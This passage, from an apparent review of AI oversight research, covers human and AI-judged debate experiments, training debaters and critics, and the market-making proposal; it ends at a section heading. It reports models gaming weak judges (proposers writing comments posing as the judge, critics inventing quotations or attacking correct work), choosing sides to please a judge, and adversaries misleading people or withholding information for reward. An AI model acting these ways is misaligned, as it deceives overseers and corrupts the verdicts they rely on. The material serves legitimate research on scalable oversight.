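In these studies, only the condition with a related question tested people on something the debaters hadn't argued about, and the result was not significantly above chance.

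It's also unclear what the related question measured. The true and false answers to every question matched the two general statements about the topic, so someone who finished the debate believing that supersonic airliners had existed could answer a question about an accident in 2000 by choosing the option in which one was carrying passengers. The results fit this explanation. Among people who started with the wrong general belief, 31.3% had answered the first question correctly and 47.9% answered the related one correctly. Among people who started with the right belief, 73.2% had answered the first question correctly and 70.7% answered the related one correctly.

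Correcting a general belief has some value, and a verdict on a single question can't show that it happened. But a person could pass this test after learning one fact. A harder test would include related questions that the general belief doesn't settle, and would compare people who read the debate with people who read one sentence stating the general truth. Nobody tested whether the effect lasted.

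### Voting helped and discussion didn't

Carro and colleagues also used their data to simulate juries, counting the votes of 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When confident voters were given more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant and larger than in any condition without voting.

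Much of this follows from majority voting, which pushes accuracy away from 50% and so makes a group look worse than its members before a debate and better after one. If three independent people each go from 46% to 59%, their majority goes from 44% to 63%. Individuals in these groups gained 13 points, so a gain of about 19 for their majorities is roughly what independent errors would produce. The result is still encouraging for juries, because strongly shared errors would have made the gain smaller.

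In the discussion conditions, people then entered a chat room. Some talked to other participants for three to ten minutes. Others each talked to two AI models, one arguing for each answer, without being told what they were talking to. Both kinds of discussion made people about five points more confident without significantly changing their accuracy. Consultancy likewise raised confidence but didn't improve judgement.

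The same debates gave mixed results with AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, not a significant change, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models already got most of the answers right, so there were fewer errors for debate to correct and more right answers for it to overturn. When the researchers instructed models to hold false beliefs, debate corrected some of them and made others worse.

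### How much depends on being able to check

Four of the studies compared debate with consultancy, and debate came out ahead by roughly the same amount in each.

| Study | What judges could check | Debaters | Pressure to win | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Verified quotations | People | A leaderboard | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | GPT-4 Turbo | Best of 16 arguments | 88% | 78% |
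| Rahman and colleagues | Citations and their own knowledge | GPT-4o | Instructions | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Their own knowledge | Claude Opus 4.5 | Instructions | 58% | 49% |

The steady gap of about 10 points is encouraging, given how much the subjects and debaters varied. But all four studies used consultancy with assigned answers, a baseline that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider too weak. The judges' absolute accuracy varied much more and was highest where they had genuine quotations to rely on, though the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the quotations alone. Still, nobody has shown people reaching close to 88% in a debate where they had to take the evidence on trust.

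Debates about a story hidden from the judge are also relatively easy for the honest debater. All the evidence is in one short document that both debaters have read, and a single passage often settles the question. The physics problems that the OpenAI team used in 2019 had no such passage to quote, and long arguments with hidden flaws first caused trouble in those debates.

### What training on human verdicts could change

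In all of these experiments, people responded to debaters that the researchers had instructed, paid or selected. Training would change the debaters in response to the verdicts.

A debater is rewarded for winning, whereas the studies emphasise how much debate improves judges' accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' main debate condition, people with the wrong general belief improved by 24 points but still chose the false answer 56% of the time. A debater that could recognise such people would get more reward by lying to them, even though the debate had helped them. People with the right belief chose the true answer 70% of the time, so honesty would get more reward with them. The average over both groups slightly favours honesty, but a model can learn to behave differently with different people, as the chatbots trained on simulated users' ratings did.

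Training can also find arguments that these experiments were unlikely to contain. Suppose a model writes a particular misleading but very effective argument once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that it appears among 16 samples is about 0.16%, so selecting the best of 16 will almost never find it. Over a million training arguments it would appear about 100 times, and training would make it more common each time it won.

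Average accuracy measured before training can hide this. Suppose dishonest debaters win 40% of their debates, so judges are right 60% of the time. Suppose also that 95% of their arguments are ordinary ones that win 38% of the time, and the other 5% use a trick that wins 78% of the time. If training teaches dishonest debaters to use the trick every time and honest debaters find no answer to it, judges will be right only 22% of the time. If honest debaters learn to expose the trick, accuracy could rise above 60%. A study with untrained debaters would find 60% accuracy in both cases.

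There is some reason to expect the better outcome, because the honest debater is trained too. In Khan and colleagues' experiments with AI judges, it gained more from optimisation than the dishonest one. But the models had already been through RLHF, which tends to make them reluctant or clumsy liars, and Khan and colleagues say it's unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. Training a model to win from either side might remove the clumsiness that helped judges in 2023. Michael and colleagues raise a similar worry about their human debaters, who may have missed the best dishonest strategies or given up on them too early.

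Training a debater would also take many more human judgements than even a large experiment collects. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 over their whole project. Developers would have to train mostly against a model that predicts human verdicts, as OpenAI proposed. Since people and AI judges don't seem to find the same debaters persuasive, a debater could keep getting better at convincing the model while its effect on people changed in a different way. To check for this, researchers would have to stop at several points during training, show the latest debates to new people on questions with known answers, and then ask those people something the debaters hadn't prepared them for.

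## Experiments with AI judges in the human's place

Training a debater takes more verdicts than people can practically give. Even the small training runs in Wang's study of judge hacking used 64 verdicts per step for at least 150 steps, or at least 9,600 verdicts per run. At ten minutes per verdict, a person would need at least 1,600 hours to judge one run, and Wang did about 40 runs. Researchers who study training therefore replace the human judge with an AI, usually one weaker than the debaters, to imitate a person overseeing a more capable system.

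Results with AI judges may not carry over to people, who responded differently in the experiments by Khan, Carro and their colleagues. The judge and the debaters also often come from the same family of models. Kenton and colleagues warn that a human overseeing a superhuman AI might fail in different ways. An AI judge with fixed parameters starts every debate afresh, so these experiments can measure verdicts but not whether a debate would leave a person better able to answer the next question.

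### Weak judges and untrained debaters

In 2024, Google DeepMind made the first broad comparison in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued before up to four judges, most of them weaker models, on 128 questions from each of nine datasets. In three datasets, the debaters could quote from an article the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included maths, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

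Debate beat consultancy with assigned answers on all nine. When the article was hidden, most judges also did better with debate than when they answered alone, although judges who read the article did better still. When nothing was hidden, debate gave the weaker judges a small advantage or none over answering alone. Much of debate's success with hidden articles may therefore have come from passing on information, and less of it from exposing bad reasoning.

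The researchers also looked at cases where the AI argued for the answer it would have given anyway, which was right 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of task. When the AI argued alone, it convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so training on those verdicts would reinforce the model's mistakes along with its correct answers. When an opponent argued against it, the judge rejected far more of the wrong answers but also accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones.

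### When a critic's opinion helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge who can already see everything. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or to a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids. A copy of the same model then argued that the solution was right or wrong, whichever it believed, and a weaker model judged. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution without a critic.

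They scored judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything gets a low score even if most solutions are right. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, without critic → with critic |
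|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution, and the judge checked the critic's argument. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's argument without testing it. The debaters' model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone was not enough for success.

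Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. The three successful pairings were also the most capable. The first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues used a simpler prompt, because the judge working without a critic did better with that prompt.

Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. Nearly all of this improvement came from the critic's first statement. Judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether or not they saw the later exchanges.

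The successful judges scored within three points of the critic, so the critic's accuracy was close to an upper limit on theirs. That is fine if the critic argues for its own assessment, as it did here. In most debate training, however, the critic is rewarded for getting the proposer's solution rejected.

### Choosing the side the judge will like

An AI that can choose which side to argue may choose the one its audience favours. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They first asked four models for their views several times, in different words, and dropped any question on which a model was inconsistent. Then they described a judge with the opposite outlook and asked each model which side it wanted to argue. For example, a model that put duty above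 retribution might face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice.

The models often switched from their earlier view to the side that the description suggested the judge would prefer. Without a description, they rarely argued against their earlier view. Having an opponent didn't reliably prevent switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often as lone advisers, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates.

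The experiment doesn't show that switching helped the models persuade the judge. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and didn't play the character in the description. Models that argued for their original views persuaded it more often, which the researchers take as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But these questions had no agreed answers, so the result is more about sincerity than truth. The judge also picked the same side of a given question in 78% to 86% of repeated trials, whoever was arguing, so its own opinions probably decided many of the debates.

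Speaking order also mattered. When the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying, it won significantly more than half the time in five of six pairings. The 2024 DeepMind study had found no significant effect of turn order on accuracy, but both results can be right, because if the true answer comes second half the time, a bias towards the second speaker will help the true answer about as often as it hurts it.

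### Letting the advisers settle it

A weak judge may be unable to tell which of two strong debaters is right. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore had the two AIs try to resolve their disagreement before the judge ruled. In each round, both AIs identified the point that caused their disagreement, then either kept their answer or adopted the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five rounds.

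The questions came from three sets of expert-level multiple-choice problems. The researchers kept only the problems that exactly one of the two AIs had answered correctly.

| What the judge received | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Both AIs' separate arguments | 57.0% |
| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

Choosing between the two AIs at random would give 50%, so these judges got almost nothing from the debates. Even the separate arguments helped them more. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate than with disagreement resolution.

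The judges contributed little to the 62.1%, however. The AIs reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the figure mostly measures how often discussion led two models to the right answer. The stronger AI in each pair was initially right on an average of 64.6% of the questions, so a judge who knew which AI was stronger could have done better by always choosing its initial answer.

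Jiang and colleagues call it an agreement trap when both AIs settle on the same wrong answer, because the judge no longer sees any disagreement that could reveal the mistake. The researchers assume that the AIs are honest, and their experiments involved no training. If training rewarded the AIs for reaching an agreement that the judge accepts, two dishonest AIs could earn the reward by agreeing on any plausible answer, and neither would gain by exposing the other.

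### Training debaters on an AI's verdicts

The first training experiment to show a clear gain in accuracy from debate used the same hidden stories as many of the human studies. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model to win debates and another copy to persuade as a lone consultant. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had trained on human verdicts from the studies by Michael, Khan and their colleagues, which is close to OpenAI's original plan for a model that predicts what a human would decide. Before this training, GPT-4 Turbo sided with the consultant 72% of the time.

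At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became about four percentage points more accurate. The consultant's acceptance rate also rose, from 36% to about half, but the judge became no more accurate.

Training also changed how the two models argued. The debater nearly doubled the amount it quoted from the story. The consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. The debater's gains carried over almost perfectly to a different AI judge. The consultant's gains carried over much less, which suggests the consultant had learned what worked on one particular judge. Arnesen and colleagues didn't test the trained models on people.

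They also tested how much of debate's advantage came from the debaters answering each other. Judges were right 68% of the time with one consultant and 75% when they read two consultants' separate arguments side by side. Debate raised this only to 77%. Judges did as well with one-round debates, in which nobody could reply, as with two-round debates. The debaters may have been bad at refuting each other, or the judge may have ignored their refutations. Either way, the experiment gives little support to the idea that debate works because one side exposes the other's lies.

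### What judges accept when there is no opponent

Two 2026 papers show what a critic would have to prevent. In one, Zhou had small models answer school maths problems, judge their own answers and train on the results. The answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

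The possible size of this gap depends on how often the model is wrong. With $p$, $a$ and $b$ as in the example with 100 questions (the share of answers that are right, and the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong ones), the gap is

$$\text{acceptance rate} - p = (1-p)b - p(1-a) \le 1-p.$$

At 21% accuracy, the gap can't exceed 79 percentage points, and Zhou's model reached 73.5. A model that was right 95% of the time could have a gap of at most five points. Judge hacking can therefore be most severe on tasks the model usually gets wrong.

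Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. A panel of models from three developers, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. Making the judge write down its own answer before assessing the given one did work. On a smaller sample, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers this way, compared with 71.9% when it was told to recompute the solution.

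This is a large improvement, but the judge could solve 93% of these problems on its own, so it had been accepting answers it could have checked. On harder programming tasks, committing first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. The method is therefore least useful on questions the judge can't answer, which is where scalable oversight is most needed.

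Wang asked whether the speed of judge hacking depends on the judge's own quality or on its ability relative to the model's. The answer affects how long developers can rely on a judge. As models improve, a good judge might stay useful if its own quality matters most, but any fixed judge will become easier to fool if relative ability matters most.

One planned comparison paired a 0.5-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter judge, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter judge. The 3-billion judge was larger relative to its model, so if relative size determined how long a judge kept rejecting wrong answers, it should have lasted at least as long as the 7-billion judge. But its rejection rate for wrong answers halved after about 26 training steps, compared with about 90 for the 7-billion judge. A second planned comparison found a difference in the same direction.

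Across all 12 pairings, judges that were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones were fooled less. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged. Size also wasn't a reliable guide to a judge's quality. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the weakest lost 85% of its original tendency to reject wrong answers, while the strongest lost 37%.

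### Adding a critic during training

In August 2026, Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent could prevent this kind of failure. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition maths problems in three ways. In the first, a weaker Gemini model judged each solution without a critic. In the second, another copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge ruled. The third used the true answers as the reward, to show roughly how well the model could do with perfect marking.

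The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the proposer, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model's accuracy started slightly below the judge's but soon passed it.

Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.63% without a critic, 74.74% with one and 77.30% with the true answers. Debate therefore closed

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

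of the gap between training on the judge's opinion alone and training on the truth. This sounds larger than it is, because the whole gap is under five points. The ratio is also imprecise. If debate's true peak were 73.69%, the lower end of the researchers' 95% interval, and the other two figures stayed the same, the share would be 23%.

The results after the peak are more important. Without a critic, accuracy fell as training continued, while with one it levelled off. Comparing peaks favours the version without a critic, because it assumes that developers know when to stop training, which they wouldn't on tasks without an answer key.

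Without a critic, the proposer learned to write comments in its solutions as though it were the judge. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The proposer also declared problems flawed and adopted an authoritative tone. The judge's parameters never changed, but its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, these tricks mostly disappeared, and the judge kept working through the solutions step by step.

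### Why the critic needed a word limit

At first the critic often conceded that the solution was right, but by the end of training it rarely did, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It sometimes found real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and used bold type and capital letters to announce catastrophic flaws.

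In early experiments without word limits, the critic's messages grew longer and it soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to trust long answers. Accuracy then collapsed. When the critic always wins, the proposer has nothing to learn from, because right and wrong solutions both earn close to zero. The researchers therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to how far it went over. The limits did not apply to the critic's private reasoning.

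Kenton and colleagues defend some of this aggression by comparing the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer, so they can accept a dishonest critic as long as it improves that answer. But a person who read the debate to make a decision would be exposed to the dishonest criticism.

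In another experiment, the researchers used the true answers to train one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong and another to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. The first became accurate, but the second improved only slowly, so knowing the truth didn't make it much easier to convince this judge. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from.

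When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to 50 words, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Letting the proposer reply helped, and accuracy with the weakened judge was then almost the same as with the standard judge and no reply. The proposer's replies weren't especially honest either, and included accusations in capital letters, but they seemed to draw the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

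The researchers also told the proposer to give wrong answers. It did so at first, then learned to ignore the instruction because solving the problem earned more reward. This is a fairly mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might not stop so easily.

### Better proposals with worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with those of a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a proposer and a critic on maths problems. Both roles used a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and the main judge was a Llama model with 8 billion. The proposer's solutions improved more with debate than without a critic, though less than when the reward was based on the true answers. But the judge became worse at judging, because the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly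 rejected correct work.

In the longer version of the debate, the critic sometimes agreed with the proposer in its first message and then condemned the solution in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge also became harsher, but more slowly. These results come from a single run of each version, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

It may seem odd that proposals could improve while verdicts got worse. The reason is that training compares each proposal with others for the same question, so the proposer learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong proposals. Suppose one judge is lenient and another is harsh:

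| | Lenient judge | Harsh judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted | 90% | 40% |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 60% | 10% |
| Advantage of being right | 30 points | 30 points |
| Correct verdicts if 90% of proposals are right | 85% | 45% |

Both judges give the proposer the same incentive to be right, even though the harsh one gets most of its verdicts wrong. A developer who wants a better maths model could therefore use either, but someone relying on the verdict to decide whether to use a particular solution would much prefer the lenient one. The incentive disappears if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, as nearly happened in DeepMind's experiments without word limits.

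### Whether the critic needs training

In principle, debate should work because the critic improves along with the proposer. Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, tested this in 2026 using best-of-N selection instead of training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A smaller Qwen model then scored the exchanges.

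If $J(x, c)$ is the judge's confidence in solution $x$ after reading critique $c$, perfect selection on both sides would find

$$\max_x \min_c J(x, c).$$

This is the solution that does best against its most damaging critique. Real training wouldn't find it exactly, so the researchers used weaker selection. If they rank $N$ solutions from lowest to highest score and draw $n$ of them with replacement, the solution at rank $r$ is the best of those drawn with probability

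$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite is selected 18% of the time in ten random draws and 2% of the time in one. The researchers used the formula to vary the pressure on the proposer and the critic separately without generating more text.

When the judge worked alone, selecting solutions for its approval raised that approval but made the chosen programs less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. Choosing the critic's most damaging attacks made almost no further difference on programming problems, logic puzzles or formal maths proofs. Giving the proposer a reply improved accuracy on the programming problems and logic puzzles but reduced it on the proofs, where the proposer gained more from extra time to think.

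This seems to conflict with DeepMind's experience. Kenton and colleagues report that in early experiments, training with a fixed critic did no better than training without one, and they conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. The difference may come from how strongly each method optimizes the proposer. Selection rarely finds unusual tricks, but over a long training run the proposer can learn one that gets past a fixed critic and then use it on every problem. Arcadia Alignment accepts that a trained critic might start to matter only once the proposer has learned to beat an untrained one.

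The null result is also uncertain. The main experiment covered 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier with stronger selection of critiques. To keep costs down, the researchers turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so critics often gave the judge reason to distrust them by raising several false objections before finding a real one.

### Why the training results differ

These experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing their headline results can't show which difference mattered.

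| Study | Room to improve at the start | Who speaks last | Judge | Proposals | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Debaters argue for assigned answers | Both at once | GPT-4 Turbo, without the story | Not measured | Improved |
| Kenton and colleagues | Considerable | Critic, or proposer in the longer version | Weaker Gemini model | Improved slightly | Held up well |
| Wells and colleagues | Little, until the researchers shortened the model's reasoning | Critic | Much smaller Llama model | Improved | Got worse |

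A model's starting skill affects how much reward the critic can earn honestly. If 90% of proposals are right, a critic that wins only by finding real errors will win one debate in ten, compared with three in ten if 70% are right. Any further reward has to come from getting correct work rejected. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' model had almost mastered its problems before Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, and that the judging was also close to its ceiling. Kenton and colleagues' own model still had a lot to learn in both roles.

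Turn order and word limits both affect how easily the critic can exploit the judge. Wells and colleagues' critic could reverse its position unanswered because it spoke last. DeepMind's critic also spoke last in the main experiment, but letting the proposer reply made no difference with the standard judge, so speaking last is not enough by itself to make a debate fail. The evidence that word limits matter is stronger, because DeepMind saw accuracy collapse without them under otherwise similar conditions.

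The most consistent finding is that weaker judges are easier to fool. This held in DeepMind's experiments and in Wells and colleagues', and Wang found the same without an opponent. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments with untrained debaters, debate helped the judges that checked the critic's claims but not those that repeated them. Human judges might be better or worse at checking claims than the models were, but Recchia and colleagues' experiment suggests that having time to check isn't enough.

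## Market making: predicting and moving a human's belief

Market making rewards one AI, the predictor, for forecasting the human's final belief, and another, the adversary, for moving that forecast. Unlike debate and consultancy, it does not reward either AI for winning a verdict. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) developed the idea from debate. Once no argument can move the forecast any further, the forecast should match what the human would believe after hearing everything relevant.

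### How the game works

The simplest version uses a yes/no question.

1. The predictor reads the question and any earlier arguments, then gives a probability $p_t$ that the human will end up answering yes.
2. The adversary, which can query the predictor, writes an argument meant to change that forecast as much as possible.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new forecast, $p_{t+1}$.
4. The two AIs repeat these steps until the forecasts stop changing or they run out of rounds.
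5. The human reads all the arguments and states a final probability, $p^*$.

Training minimises a loss for each AI at every step. For the predictor $M$ and the adversary $A$, the losses are

$$L_{M,t} = -p^*\ln p_t - (1-p^*)\ln(1-p_t), \qquad L_{A,t} = -|p_{t+1} - p_t|.$$

The predictor does best when every forecast $p_t$, from the first to the last, equals $p^*$. The adversary's reward is the distance between one forecast and the next. After the last argument, the human's stated belief can replace the missing next forecast.

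The name comes from prediction markets. Suppose a share costs 50 cents and pays $1 if a statement turns out to be true. A trader who can raise the statement's probability to 90% could spend $10 on 20 shares, act, and then hold shares worth $18. If the price were already 90 cents, the same action would earn nothing. So if the price stays steady while such traders are in the market, it should already reflect everything they could do. In market making, the traders' actions are arguments, and the price is a forecast of the human's belief.

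After training, developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary. Someone with a new question gets a forecast of what a person would believe after a long exchange of arguments, but doesn't see the arguments. The forecast could be useful if it is right, but it doesn't help the asker answer the next question on their own. Hubinger accepts that a yes or no might not be much use without an explanation, and describes a version in which the predictor forecasts the full text of the human's final answer. That text could include reasons, though they would still be a prediction of what a human would write.

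### A detour through a false belief

Suppose a human starts at 0.5 on some question, and one decisive argument would move them to 0.9. There is also a misleading argument that would move them to 0.1, but it stops working once they have heard the decisive one. Early in training, the predictor might simply report what the human believes at the moment. The adversary then earns 0.4 for the decisive argument. If it misleads the human first and corrects them afterwards, it earns

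$$|0.1 - 0.5| + |0.9 - 0.1| = 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2.$$

An adversary that maximizes its total reward over the conversation will take the detour. One that considers only the current step has no reason to prefer the detour, because each opening argument gives a reward of 0.4.

The predictor's loss depends on the human's final belief, so it should learn to forecast 0.9 before the first argument. It should also stay at 0.9 after the misleading argument, if a correction reliably follows.

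| Adversary's route | Forecasts early in training | Reward | Forecasts once the predictor expects 0.9 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive argument only | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
| Misleading argument, then correction | 0.5, 0.1, 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |

But an adversary that plans ahead can make itself hard to predict. Suppose it always misleads the human, waits until the last round, and then corrects them only half the time. The best forecast before the last round is 0.5, and the adversary earns 0.4 whether or not it corrects the human. Half the humans end up with a belief of 0.1. This adversary loses nothing by waiting, because it maximizes its total reward. An adversary that maximized only its reward for the current step would correct the human immediately, since that earns 0.4 now and waiting earns nothing. The predictor would then learn to predict the correction.

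This is why Hubinger wants both AIs to be myopic, meaning that they try to do well only on the current step. The requirement also addresses an objection to Katja Grace's older scheme, which would pay a liar whenever the liar's information changed your mind. Paul Christiano had concluded that the scheme wouldn't work because the liar could collect more money by splitting the information into tiny pieces. Under Hubinger's rule, splitting alone doesn't help, because four shifts of 0.1 in the same direction add up to the same 0.4 as a single shift. Reversals and unpredictability do increase the reward.

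The predictor needs to be myopic for a different reason. Even a perfect forecast has some loss unless the human ends up certain. With the formula above, the lowest possible loss is 0.69 if the human ends at 50%, 0.33 at 90% and 0.06 at 99%. A predictor that could influence the human would lower its loss by making them more certain, whether or not the human was right. Hubinger wants the predictor to forecast as though its forecasts had no effect on the outcome.

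To enforce myopia, Hubinger suggests adding a penalty based on what the human finds when inspecting both models with the predictor's help. A debater has to plan within a debate but not across debates, so an inspector would have to determine how far ahead it was planning. In market making, any planning beyond the current step is a warning sign, which might be easier to detect. These inspections depend on tools for reading a model's internal workings, and Hubinger acknowledges that nobody knows whether those tools would be good enough.

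### A stable belief can be wrong

The game stops when arguments no longer move the forecast, which can happen while the human still believes something false. One commenter on *AI safety via market making* imagined a first argument that misleads the human and also persuades them not to read any others. The adversary's later arguments then have no effect, so the forecasts settle on the false belief and the predictor scores well for predicting it. The commenter noted that debate seems to have the same weakness.

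Hubinger also accepted that some false arguments might convince people more than any true one, even after they have heard every rebuttal. He tentatively thought market making would probably still do better than debate, because the adversary can argue for any position, not just the two the debaters chose. He also suggested borrowing cross-examination from debate, so that at each step the adversary could question a copy of itself from the previous step and point out any lies. Exposing a lie should move the forecast a long way and so earn a large reward, but only if the human believes the exposure over the lie.

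Some questions might take far too long to settle. Another commenter gave the example of someone in 1690 asking whether liberal democracy was a good idea, which people have argued about for centuries and are still confused about. If training stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor would learn to forecast whatever the human thought at that point, which might depend mostly on their background and psychology. Hubinger preferred to continue until the forecasts converged, but couldn't say what the predictor would do with a question that took much longer to settle than any in its training. He guessed that simply scaling up the methods of the time would produce a deceptive model. He thought market making was a good training goal, but didn't claim to know how to make a model pursue it.

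### When silence pays

The adversary might also keep useful information to itself. Suppose both AIs can see a large number of coins, but the human can look at only one at a time and assumes that half of the unseen coins are heads. In the commenter's version of this example, there are many more coins than rounds. If 600 of 1,000 coins are heads and each of ten arguments reveals one coin at random, the human will see six heads on average and estimate

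$$6 + \frac{990}{2} = 501.$$

The predictor does well by forecasting about 501, although both AIs know the answer is 600. The adversary earns a small reward for every coin. If the predictor gave the true answer from the start and nothing could move that answer, the adversary would earn nothing, so the commenter doubted that training would produce this outcome. With fewer coins, the adversary might learn to stay silent some of the time to make itself harder to predict.

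Hubinger replied that this adversary isn't myopic in the sense he meant. A myopic adversary should choose the best argument against the current predictor and ignore how its own habits have shaped what the predictor learned. The commenter asked how anyone would train such an adversary. Hubinger answered that ordinary reinforcement learning on single steps at least wouldn't discourage this myopia, but a guarantee would require additional constraints. The commenter still expected this part of the scheme to fail.

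Hubinger's definition doesn't remove the problem completely. In the earlier example, suppose the predictor forecasts 0.9 and the adversary has one round left in which to give the decisive argument. Giving it earns nothing, because the human ends at 0.9 as predicted. Staying silent leaves the human at 0.5 and earns 0.4. But if the adversary always stayed silent, the predictor would learn to forecast 0.5, and then speaking would earn 0.4. The two can settle only when speaking and silence pay equally. If $v_k$ is the forecast with $k$ rounds left and the argument still unsaid, this means

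$$0.9 - v_k = v_k - v_{k-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v_k = 0.9 - \frac{0.4}{2^k}.$$

The first forecast is 0.7 with one round, 0.85 with three and almost exactly 0.9 with ten. If training reaches this equilibrium instead of cycling, more rounds solve the problem when a single argument settles the question. They help much less in the coin example, where the human would need hundreds of arguments.

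### Trusting forecasts that nobody can check

The coin example shows how little a human can learn from a short series of arguments. Unlike a debater, the market-making adversary has no opponent in the same round to dispute its claims, so the human has less reason to take them on trust.

Hubinger proposed letting the adversary cite the predictor's own forecasts. Suppose the question is the sum of 12, 7, 30 and 5, and the human can add only two numbers at a time. The adversary points out that the predictor gives 19 for the first two numbers and 35 for the last two, and the human checks that 19 plus 35 is 54. The human checks only one addition, however long the list is. If the human listens only to arguments of this form, the predictor has to be right about a list of one number, because the human can look at it. It then has to be right about lists of two, and so on, because the adversary could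 use such an argument to move any wrong forecast.

The original objector replied that this requires the human to trust forecasts they can't verify, which is dangerous while the predictor is still learning. If the adversary cited a wrong forecast and the human believed it, that mistaken belief would become the predictor's training target. Two wrong forecasts could also support each other. The adversary might defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing a forecast that 2 + 5 = 8, and later defend "2 + 5 = 8" by citing the forecast that 8 − 5 = 2. In debate, the human sees the whole line of argument, so the opponent can point out a short circular argument.

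Another commenter thought the circles might resolve on their own. People who understood the system would know that a half-trained predictor is more reliable on simpler questions, so they would trust arguments that build up from simpler cases, and correct answers would gradually spread to harder ones. But outside subjects like arithmetic, it's often unclear which of two questions is simpler. Hubinger believed that a human could in theory insist on simpler cases for any question a computer can answer, but the objector doubted that people could do this in practice.

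Small errors also accumulate. Adding 1,024 numbers this way takes 1,023 additions. If each addition independently has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, all of them will be correct only 36% of the time. A third commenter made the general point that training might not reward the right answer on long problems, because the predictor will probably have made a mistake somewhere.

### The claim about every computable problem
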